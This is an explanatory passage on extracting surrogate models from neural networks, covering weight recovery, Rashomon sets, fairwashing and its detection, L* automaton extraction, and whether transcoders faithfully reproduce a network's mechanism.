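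4. Follow the remaining creases, which belong to later layers, to the points where they cross the creases of earlier neurons. They bend there, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons.

The proof assumes that the network is fully connected with ReLU neurons and that the researcher can observe exact outputs at any inputs they choose. It also assumes that each neuron leaves a visible crease wherever it switches on or off, and that the creases of connected neurons cross. The theorem excludes a set of exceptional networks that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing. One such exception is a network in which two neurons have identical incoming weights. These neurons share a crease, and the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights.

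If one neuron is only ever active when a neuron in the next layer is inactive, a small change to the weight between them never affects the output, so no amount of querying could reveal the weight's exact value. Rolnick and Körding show that networks with extra ambiguities like this make up a non-negligible share of all networks.

In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. Most layers were only ten neurons wide, although some networks took 784-pixel images of handwritten digits as input. The method occasionally missed a few second-layer weights, and it fails if the network's owner adds noise to the outputs. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) criticizes the method for needing many queries and not recovering the exact architecture. The theorem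 covers the architecture too, so this criticism is presumably about how the method performs in practice.

This is a much stronger result than a fresh-sample test could give, even one with 10,000 random inputs, because the researcher chooses inputs to locate creases and knows what kind of network produced them. The method wouldn't work on the toy tomato network if only its six permitted inputs were available, because locating a crease requires trying values in between. Even when the method succeeds, the researcher still has to explain the weights it recovers. Most researchers who extract circuits already have access to the weights, so they don't need to recover them.

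### Good models that rely on different variables

Models of ordinary data have a related problem, because many datasets have a large number of models that predict about equally well but use the data in different ways. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same murder.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues show this with data from the credit-scoring company FICO. They trained several types of model to predict who would default on a loan, then measured how much each model relied on particular variables.

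| Model | Accuracy | Reliance on outside risk score | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on share of credit limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models' accuracies differ by less than the variation between test samples, which was about two percentage points. But the share of the credit limit that a person had used was the most important of the three variables in the logistic regression, while it made no difference in the additive model.

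The reliance figures use a measure from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. To calculate it, one scrambles a variable by swapping its values between people, then compares the model's errors:

reliance = (average error with the variable scrambled) ÷ (average error without scrambling)

A value of 1 means that the model doesn't need the variable. A value of 2 means that its error doubles without it.

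Fisher and colleagues also give a formal definition of the Rashomon set. It takes a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and contains every model f in the class for which

average error of f ≤ average error of the reference model + ε

They then find the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among all the models in the set, and call this range *model class reliance*. A range of 1.0 to 1.1 would mean that no good model in the class relies much on the variable. A range of 1.0 to 3.0 would mean that some good models rely heavily on it and others not at all, so we could infer little about the others from one model's reliance.

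Surrogates for a network also form a Rashomon set, with the network's outputs in place of the true answers. Real outcomes are noisy, but the outputs of a network that always gives the same output for the same input are not. Two people with identical credit records may behave differently, so even the best model of real outcomes makes mistakes. Rudin and colleagues describe work showing that such noise is one cause of large Rashomon sets. A researcher can also get the network's output for a new input at any time, whereas a bank can't create a borrower with a chosen credit record and wait to see if they default.

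Researchers who extract models can therefore rule out many rival surrogates that a data analyst could not. If two surrogates differ on some input, running the network on that input shows that at least one of them is wrong. Such an input can be hard to find when there are many possible inputs, but in principle this test rules out every surrogate whose outputs differ from the network's. It cannot rule out surrogates that match the network on every input, like the XOR formulas.

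### Two inputs that move together

Random sampling can easily miss the inputs on which two surrogates give different outputs. Suppose a network that controls a heater outputs the reading of one thermometer, x1. A second thermometer in the same room gives a reading, x2, that has a correlation of 0.99 with x1. Without looking inside the network, a researcher proposes a surrogate that outputs x2.

Suppose both readings have been rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

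average of (x1 − x2)² = 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.99) = 0.02

R² = 1 − 0.02 ÷ 1 = 0.98

The R² will stay near 0.98 on any large new sample from the same room, so the surrogate has excellent predictive stability. But it uses a variable that the network ignores, so an engineer who relied on it to decide which thermometer to repair would choose the wrong one.

The surrogate fails once someone sets the two readings separately. If they vary independently, with the same spread as before, the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's outputs rises to 2 and R² falls to −1, which is worse than always guessing the average. A single query with x1 at 1 and x2 at −1 reveals the problem, because the network outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs −1. A random sample of the original data would almost never include such a case. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a gap of 2 between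 them is about 14 standard deviations from the mean gap of zero.

Fisher and colleagues discuss the same situation with age and accumulated wealth, which tend to rise together and might both predict a promotion. They suggest a second measure, *conditional* reliance, which scrambles a variable only among cases that share the same value of the other. This avoids impossible combinations, such as one thermometer reading 30°C and the other 5°C. But low conditional reliance doesn't mean that a model barely uses the variable. The heater network uses only x1, and scrambling x1 freely gives an average squared error of 2, while scrambling it only among cases with the same x2 gives an error of about 0.04. (The network reproduces its own output perfectly, so its normal error is zero and the ratio is undefined.) The second error is small because x1 contains little information that x2 lacks.

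### Reporting what the good models share

If many surrogates fit equally well, a researcher can report what they have in common instead of picking one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this whenever a task isn't identifiable. For the system with two copying nodes, a researcher using only normal outputs would report that either pathway is sufficient and that the evidence fits both.

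The heater shows how useful this can be. Consider every surrogate of the form

a × x1 + b × x2

that has an R² of at least 0.98. The weight a can be anywhere from about 0 to 2, and b anywhere from about −1 to 1, so neither weight on its own is informative. But their sum always lies between 0.86 and 1.14. Every good surrogate therefore agrees that if both readings rise by one unit, the output rises by about one unit, and this is true of the network. They disagree about what happens if only one reading rises, so a careful report would leave that open.

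The approach is less useful for XOR. All 56 formulas produce the same table of outputs, which the researcher already had, and their intermediate steps have too little in common for the researcher to describe a mechanism.

Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, but its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. Using records of 3,373 people, they considered a flexible class of models that predict the scores from five variables. Among the models with close to the lowest error, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex, or unmeasured variables that stand in for them, play at most a modest role in the scores.

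The two ranges don't overlap, which is a stronger finding than any single surrogate could have given. But the ranges describe the surrogates, so to apply them to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues had to assume that at least one good model in their class relied on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does. The heater's surrogates meet this kind of condition because the class includes the network's own formula (a = 1 and b = 0). Nobody outside the company can check whether COMPAS meets it.

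Finding a whole Rashomon set also takes a lot of computation. Rudin and colleagues describe algorithms that can list every good model of certain simple types, including small decision trees, often within minutes. Fisher and colleagues left the calculation of these ranges for neural networks as an open problem. Researchers who work with complicated models usually have to train a limited number and compare them, which may miss the members of the set that disagree most.

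In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) used this approach to test whether explanations agree across good models. They trained 85 models on California house prices and another 85 on wine quality, then kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. They explained each model's predictions with LIME and with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features by how much each one contributes. Then they changed the features slightly to see which ones the models actually responded to.

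SHAP ranked different features as most important in 10% of comparisons between pairs of models for housing and 12% for wine. If such a difference were real, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. That was not the case in 76% of the disagreements for housing and 66% for wine, about as often as with random explanations. Many of the apparent differences between models therefore seem to have come from SHAP.

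Agreement was hard to interpret too. With LIME, pairs of models disagreed in only 3% of comparisons for housing and fewer than 1% for wine. One feature may dominate in all of the models, or LIME's simple local surrogates may make different models look alike. Spieker and colleagues could not tell which. All 16 housing models were also variants of gradient boosting, so even real agreement among them might not extend to good models of other kinds.

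## Surrogates that agree on samples and diverge elsewhere

If many surrogates match a model about equally well, whoever publishes the explanation can choose among them. A company accused of discrimination has a reason to choose one that makes its model look fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and presented a program that chooses such surrogates.

In one hypothetical case, a company makes decisions with a *black box*, a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Rejected applicants complain, and an auditor demands an explanation. The company hands over a simple surrogate that has high fidelity but treats men and women much more equally than the black box does.

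### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

The company needs a measure of unfairness. A common one is the *statistical parity gap*, the difference between the shares of two groups that get a favourable prediction. The company then searches a class of simple models for the surrogate S that solves

maximise fidelity(S), subject to unfairness(S) ≤ ε

on the people whose decisions it has to explain. It sets the limit ε below the black box's own unfairness. Apart from the limit, this is the ordinary way to fit a surrogate.

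The fidelity score gives little protection against fairwashing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a black box approves loans for 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. A surrogate built honestly gets 5% of the approvals and 5% of the rejections wrong in both groups. A fairwashed one rejects 50 of the men the black box approved and approves 50 of the women it rejected. Both surrogates match the black box on 95% of applicants, but the fairwashed one shrinks the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 10.

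| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 500 | 300 | 0.20 | |
| Honest surrogate | 500 | 320 | 0.18 | 95% |
| Fairwashed surrogate | 450 | 350 | 0.10 | 95% |

The two surrogates have the same fidelity overall, among men, and among women. But the fairwashed surrogate halves the apparent gap between the two groups because all its errors narrow that gap.

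With two equally large groups, a surrogate must disagree with the black box on at least 5% of people to shrink the gap by 0.10. Less disagreement is needed if one group is small. If women were only 10% of applicants, the company could shrink the gap by 0.10 by changing the surrogate's answers for a tenth of the women, which is 1% of all applicants. This kind of fairwashing needs some disagreement, since a surrogate that matched every decision would show the same gap as the black box.

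### Results on four datasets

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested how much fidelity a company would have to give up in practice. They split each of four datasets into a training set for the black boxes (67%), an explained group for fitting the surrogates (16.5%) and a test set (16.5%), and averaged the results over ten random splits.

The black boxes were a deep neural network, a random forest, and two models (AdaBoost and XGBoost) that combine many weak classifiers, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it. The surrogates were logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees. Besides the statistical parity gap, the study measured gaps between groups in the false positive rate, the true positive rate, and both together. For each combination, the researchers tried 300 values of ε.

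On the explained group, logistic regressions exceeded the fidelity shown in the last column of the table while being less than half as unfair as the black box.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Groups compared | Fidelity above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Earns over $50,000 | Women and men | 92% |
| Bank Marketing | 41,175 | Opens a term deposit | Aged 30–60 and others | 96% |
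| COMPAS | 6,150 | Reoffends within two years | African-American and Caucasian | 81% |
| Default Credit | 29,986 | Defaults on card payments | Women and men | 90% |

These figures hold for every measure of unfairness. COMPAS looks worst because fidelity was between 81% and 84% on one measure. On the other three, it was about 93% or 94%.

High fidelity can be easy to achieve here. If the black box rejected 90% of people, a surrogate that rejected everyone would have a fidelity of 90% and no gap on any of the four measures. Comparing the fairwashed surrogates with ones fitted without a fairness limit is more informative. On that one COMPAS measure, the limit lowered fidelity by 11% to 13%. Everywhere else it changed fidelity by about 5% at most, and often by less than 0.2%. An auditor who looked only at fidelity would therefore usually have little reason to suspect fairwashing.

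The 2019 experiments used only rule lists, fitted to random forests. The best one for the income data had a fidelity of 0.908 and cut the gap from 0.13 to 0.058. For the reoffending data, the best one had a fidelity of only 0.748 and cut the gap from 0.17 to 0.080. The same program could also justify single decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, it found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no gap among people similar to her.

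### New people and other black boxes

In the 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues tested whether misleading surrogates tailored to one group of people also matched the original model on another group, the test set, which played no part in fitting them. They describe the trade-off between fidelity and unfairness as similar in the two groups. Most of the surrogates passed this direct test of predictive stability, though some lost a lot of fidelity.

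The earlier study found slightly lower fidelity on new people and suggested that such surrogates might be less convincing if more people joined the complaint. The later results largely undermine that suggestion. They are also unsurprising, because a simple model trained with a fairness limit should generalise about as well as one trained without it.

The surrogates also matched black boxes they were not fitted to. On the income data, a logistic regression fitted to the neural network, with the gap in false positives limited to 0.05, matched the network on 95% of people, AdaBoost on 94%, the random forest on 95% and XGBoost on 93%. A company that replaced its model could therefore keep using the old explanation.

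This is less surprising than it sounds, because the neural network and each of the other black boxes gave the same answer for about 96% of people. If a surrogate differs from the first model on 5% of people, and the second model differs from the first on 4%, the surrogate can differ from the second on at most 9%. Transfer meant less where the fairness limit was hard to meet. With one measure limited to 0.05 on COMPAS, fidelity was only about 73%, even for the black box that the surrogate was built to explain.

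### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring how much freedom the company had. The auditor fixes a level of fidelity and calculates the range of unfairness across the Rashomon set of surrogates that reach it. The lower end comes from turning the company's problem around:

minimise unfairness(S), subject to error(S) ≤ v

where error(S) measures how far S is from the black box's decisions. In the loan example, a fidelity of 95% would allow any gap from 0.10 to 0.30 if the surrogates were flexible enough. If the range stays close to the black box's own gap, a company can't do much fairwashing. If it reaches zero, a fair-looking surrogate is no evidence that the black box is fair. For the neural networks, the range was wider on the income data than on COMPAS, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier there.

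The range shows only what a company could have done. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) tries to detect whether it did so. The test treats the black box's decisions as correct, calculates the surrogate's true and false positive rates for each group, and measures how far those rates differ between the two groups. In the loan example, the honest surrogate has the same rates for both sexes. The fairwashed one approves 90% of the men and 100% of the women whom the black box approved, and none of the men and 7% of the women whom the black box rejected.

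In their experiments, the divergence grew as fairwashing became more severe. For decision trees that explained a random forest on COMPAS, halving the gap quadrupled the divergence. But how well the test works depends on its threshold. On COMPAS, a company that knew about the test could still pass a threshold of 0.2 with a surrogate that had no gap, although the AdaBoost model it explained had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that escaped detection had a gap of 0.107.

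A very low threshold would also flag honest companies, so no test of this kind can eliminate the problem. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that an imperfect surrogate of an unfair model understates the gap even when its errors are spread evenly. The honest loan surrogate, for example, shows a gap of 0.18 instead of 0.20.

A simpler way to measure the statistical parity gap is to calculate it directly from the black box's decisions, which anyone who can check the surrogate's fidelity already has. But the company must not choose the sample, because it could select data that make an unfair model look fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies audits in which a company does this and tests statistical methods for detecting it.

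### Explanations that leave out race and gender

A surrogate can also mislead through the variables it uses, even when its fidelity is perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with a version of the two thermometers example in which a forbidden variable and a permitted one always have the same value.

They then tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They surveyed 47 law students about which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most often wanted. The model was a readable set of rules, so they could also show it to people directly.

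Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main study. Each saw either the model or one of three surrogates and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity on held-out data | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
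| Surrogate with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The three fidelity scores are nearly equal, so they can't explain the difference between 10% and 88%. The participants' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared. A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

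The other six students could query the model through an interactive tool, for example to check how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that letting people choose their own questions helps.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP, on people without expertise in machine learning. The better people understood biased models, the less they trusted them, mainly because they noticed the bias. So trust in a model is a poor sign that its explanation was good. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) padded explanations with components that were correct but useless for judging whether a model was fair, and showed that even true statements can mislead.

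Explanations of single decisions can also be cherry-picked. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application a bank rejects. The bank tells her that she would have succeeded with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have succeeded if she had been a man. The researchers found that auditors could hardly distinguish cherry-picked explanations from honest ones, even with full access to the procedure that generated them, because honest explanations vary so much. They recommend setting the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect abuse later.

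A company can even design a black-box model to fool a particular explanation method. In one attack on LIME and SHAP, the model discriminates against real applicants but relies on a harmless variable when it receives the unrealistic altered copies that these methods use. The explanation then names the harmless variable. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated this attack to test AXE, a new score for explanations. AXE always rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones.

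### Searching for disagreements

Anyone who can query the black box can try inputs chosen to expose a problem, instead of relying on a sample to include them. To test the bail model, they could take one defendant's record, change only the race, and see whether the prediction changes. Computer scientists have developed systematic ways to search for such inputs, especially for machines that read sequences of symbols.

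The best-known method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns a machine with a finite number of states by sending a "teacher" two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. An *equivalence query* checks whether a complete proposed machine is right. If it is wrong, the teacher must supply a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the two machines differ.

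Suppose the hidden machine accepts any sequence of 0s and 1s that never has three 0s in a row. A simplified run of L* looks like this:

1. The learner asks about the empty sequence, 0 and 1. The machine accepts all three, so the learner proposes a machine with one state that accepts everything.
2. The teacher answers with the counterexample 000.
3. The learner compares 0 with 00. The machine accepts both, but if each is followed by another 0, it accepts the first (00) and rejects the second (000). It must therefore be in different states after 0 and after 00.
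4. The learner continues in this way until it knows where each symbol leads from each state, then proposes a new machine. It ends with four states: three for having just read no, one or two 0s, and one for having already read three in a row.

L* adds a state only when an observed difference in behaviour requires one, so it always produces the smallest machine that fits. It would return a two-state machine for the four-state odd-or-even counter from the previous section.

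*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L* to recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, called the state, after each symbol. One can answer a membership query by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard to answer because the network may have infinitely many possible states.

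They got around this by dividing the network's states into a few regions and treating each region as one state of a second, rough machine. The program looks for sequences on which the rough machine conflicts with L*'s proposal, then runs the network on them. If the network's output differs from the proposal's, that sequence is a counterexample. If not, the regions were too coarse, so the program splits one and continues. It uses the network's internal states to choose which sequences to test, but every counterexample it returns is a real difference between the outputs of the network and the proposal.

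One network had learned to recognise sequences of letters and brackets in which every bracket is properly closed. It made no errors on its roughly 44,600 training sequences. The researchers extracted a surrogate twice, with 400 seconds for each attempt, and changed only the source of the counterexamples:

| Source of counterexamples | Number found | Deepest nesting the surrogate handled | Fidelity on the training sequences |
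|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| Random sampling | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |

Random sampling did badly because random strings almost never have properly closed brackets. A surrogate that rejects nearly everything will therefore agree with the network on almost all random strings. The guided search also found that the network wrongly accepted a sequence with unbalanced brackets.

Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds. The search did not lead to a good surrogate, however, as the last one it proposed had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing on the training examples. Looking for counterexamples can disprove a simple account of a network even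 when nobody has a better one. Weiss and colleagues found such errors in many networks with perfect test scores, and advise treating those scores "with extreme caution".

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) also used L*, to check whether networks met a stated requirement, and found misclassified inputs faster than random sampling did. It often found a whole family of these inputs, formed by repeating part of an input any number of times, which points to a flaw in what the network learned rather than an isolated error.

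### When a search can certify agreement

A search that finds no disagreement can prove that none exists, but only in special cases. The simplest is when the search has tried every possible input. Another is when the target machine has a known maximum number of states and the search has tried every sequence up to the length that this maximum requires.

Even a very long test can miss a model's errors if it assumes too low a maximum number of states. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) reports attempts to learn models of ordinary computer programs. For one program, L* produced a model with 25 states, which passed a systematic test that took 13 hours and 246 million queries. Tests of that type catch every error if the program has at most a few more states than the model, but this program had far more. A second method, *fuzzing*, makes random changes to inputs and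 keeps the ones that cause the program to run new parts of its code. Using counterexamples from fuzzing, a learner found 334 states in 21 seconds with fewer than 17,000 queries.

A correct "yes" to an equivalence query would also certify agreement on every input, but Weiss and colleagues think answering such queries correctly is probably intractable for recurrent networks. They acknowledge that their own search can stop when the rough machine and the proposed surrogate match each other but not the network. If a researcher answers the queries by random sampling, the final surrogate gets only the usual sampling limit on its error rate, adjusted for the number of proposals tested.

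Better search methods can't find every difference between a surrogate and the original model because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two models can differ in ways that no efficient search limited to black-box queries will find.

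## Tests on networks whose mechanism was known in advance

Researchers can check whether a surrogate has the steps right only if they already know the network's steps, and for most trained networks nobody does. Some researchers therefore set a small network's weights by hand, or train a network on a task with a known algorithm, so that they know the steps in advance. They then extract a surrogate in the usual way and compare its steps with the known ones.

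If the surrogate predicts new data well but gets the network's steps wrong, the extraction method can mislead people. The test can't show how often this happens in large networks, which may be easier or harder to misdescribe than toy ones.

### How transcoders learn

The clearest tests of this kind concern transcoders, the networks that Ameisen and colleagues substituted for a language model's perceptron blocks. Researchers want a substitute because a recognisable concept typically involves very many neurons, so a circuit made of neurons can be too big to study (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

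A *per-layer transcoder* imitates one block. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of the block's input. If the sum is above a threshold, the unit becomes active and adds its own pattern of numbers, scaled by the sum, to the predicted output.

In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a unit can add a pattern to the output of its own layer and a different one to the output of each later layer. The predicted output of layer 5 is the sum of what the active units in layers 1 to 5 add to it. This design suits language models that repeat the same work over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen units when they used per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer version replaced the whole path with units in the first layer. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and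 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

Training adjusts a cross-layer transcoder's weights to make this total as small as possible:

squared error of the predicted layer outputs + λ × (sum over units of tanh(c × size × activation))

The "size" of a unit is the length of all its output patterns joined into one vector. The researcher chooses the constants λ and c. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second term roughly counts the active units. Neither term measures whether the surrogate uses the network's own steps.

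### A surrogate that memorised one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons are enough for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is −0.7, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.7. Olah trained a transcoder on lists in which each number was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the same pairs of ReLUs.

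He then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. In one experiment it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra unit that contributes

p × ReLU(s × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

For example, take s = 1 and b = 2. When the input is p, the three numbers add up to 3, so the unit outputs exactly p. If the sum is 2 or less, the unit outputs nothing. The transcoder's ordinary units for these three numbers also changed so that they no longer responded to p.

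The surrogate has memorised p, but the network processes p like any other list. A fresh sample wouldn't reveal this difference, because the surrogate gives the right output for p, which would make up about 5% of the new inputs.

A transcoder can form a memorising unit when the network itself has memorised nothing, but only if the transcoder's training data repeat an input and its training penalises active units. Without the penalty, handling p with one unit instead of three has no advantage. Olah found that the product of repetition and penalty strength determined whether memorising units formed.

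Language models very probably memorise some of their training data, so a faithful surrogate of one should contain memorising units. Someone who found such a unit in a surrogate of a real model would therefore not know whether it came from the model or from the transcoder's training.

### Matching the response to small changes

A small change to the input can reveal the memorising unit. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, the network's first three outputs change from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1, 1). The unit in the example responds only to the sum, so its outputs change to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

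The *Jacobian* is a table of such sensitivities. It lists how fast each output changes as each input changes. For the first three numbers, at the input p, the example gives:

| | Network's response to x₁, x₂, x₃ | Memorising unit's response to x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

To fix this, Olah proposes *Jacobian matching*, which adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6, even though the two outputs at p are identical. Computing full Jacobians during training would take an enormous amount of compute, so Olah instead compared how the network and the transcoder respond to a change in a random direction. This takes little compute and gives an equivalent penalty on average.

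With this penalty the memorising unit disappeared, although the units for the first three numbers were still slightly wrong. Training can also produce units with large weights that are barely active, which improve the Jacobian match while adding little to some sparsity penalties. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will contain traces of those other things, and Olah doesn't think a surrogate should reproduce them. He calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

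Other researchers have since used Jacobians to evaluate transcoders of real language models, where the true steps are unknown. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the match between the two Jacobians seemed to get worse as transcoders got larger. They point out that a transcoder can respond to small changes in only as many independent directions as it has active units, and that the sparsity penalty keeps that number low. Their alternative replaces each unit's fixed output pattern with a small linear transformation. It matched better, but this work is preliminary too.

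Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians in late layers of Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Almost all of this similarity came from units that each had weights close to those of a single neuron in the model. The remaining units reached only about 0.05 on their own. A transcoder can therefore predict a layer's outputs fairly well while responding quite differently to small changes in its input.

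### A two-step network with a one-step surrogate

Olah's surrogate had a step that the network lacked. A surrogate can also leave out a step that the network needs, even if it predicts every internal value correctly.

Olah argued that there is a limit to how far a transcoder can diverge from a network's mechanism, because it starts from the network's real internal state and has to predict what comes next. He compared this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint, because a unit can write to layers far beyond the one it reads.

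*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand, so that the first layer computes four intermediate values:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The value e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. The other three work the same way. If a and b differ, exactly one of e and f is 1, and if c and d differ, exactly one of g and h is 1. The second layer then needs only one neuron:

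i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The four intermediate values add up to 2 only if both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 in every other:

| a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 units available in each layer. When the sparsity penalty was strong enough, the transcoder never activated any units in the second layer, yet it predicted the outputs of both layers perfectly.

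Only eight of the network's first-layer units ever became active. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the function is true, and they write the final answer directly along with the intermediate values. The other four detect when the two members of a pair are equal and cancel the values that don't apply. Together, the eight units work as a lookup table that goes from the inputs to the answer in one step.

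A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data also predicted perfectly, but it had the right structure. Its second-layer units took input only from e, f, g and h, as the network's neuron does.

This failure goes further than the earlier example of two formulas for XOR, whose intermediate values differed. Here the surrogate computes every intermediate value correctly for every input, and is wrong only about which values depend on which. It makes i depend directly on a, b, c and d, whereas in the network i depends on e, f, g and h.

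No true-or-false input remains that could expose the error. Inputs between −1 and 1 might expose it, but they have no meaning for this function. Readers of an early version of the study disagreed about whether such an error matters if every prediction is right.

Changing an intermediate value does expose the difference between the network and the surrogate. In the first row of the table, forcing e to 0 makes the network's four values add up to 1, so i drops from 1 to 0. In the surrogate, i would stay at 1 because the units that compute it use only the original inputs. The researchers confirmed that the network stops working if they cut the connection between its two layers.

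### Why training favours the shortcut

The sparsity penalty increases only slightly when an active unit also writes to another layer. Suppose that c and a unit's activation are both 1, and that its output pattern for its own layer has length 1. The unit adds tanh(1), or 0.76, to the penalty before multiplication by λ. If it also writes a pattern of length 1 to the next layer, the joined patterns have length √2, and the unit adds tanh(√2), or 0.89. Using a second unit in the next layer instead would add another 0.76, about six times the 0.13 added by the extra pattern.

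The surrogate already needs active units in the first layer to predict e, f, g and h, so training can reduce the penalty by having those units write the final answer too.

The penalty also favours lookup tables in general, because inactive units add nothing to it. A table with thousands of entries incurs a small penalty if only a few are active for any one input. The total number of units limits how large the table can be. If the toy function combined ten pairs instead of two, a table with one unit for each input that makes the function true would need 1,024 units, while a network built like the original would need only 21 neurons. The researchers accept that shortcuts of this kind may be impossible in larger problems, which would force the surrogate to use intermediate steps.

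Transcoders of language models show signs of lookup tables. Lindsey and colleagues describe units that each handle a single case of addition, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other work suggests that language models add by transforming a geometric representation of the numbers. The lookup table gives correct sums but leaves out the geometric structure.

The cross-layer study suggests penalizing each layer's pattern separately, so that a unit writing to two layers would incur about the same penalty as two units. The researchers had not trained a transcoder this way when they proposed it.

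### Indirect evidence from language models

If training favours shortcuts, cross-layer transcoders of language models should do an unusually large share of their computation in early layers. To test this, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using the same 100 million tokens and 10,000 units per layer for both. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active units in every layer, but the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many as its later layers.

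They also used existing transcoders of both types for Google's Gemma 2 2B to trace which layers contributed to the model's top prediction on a range of prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the total contribution grew steadily from layer to layer, but with the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

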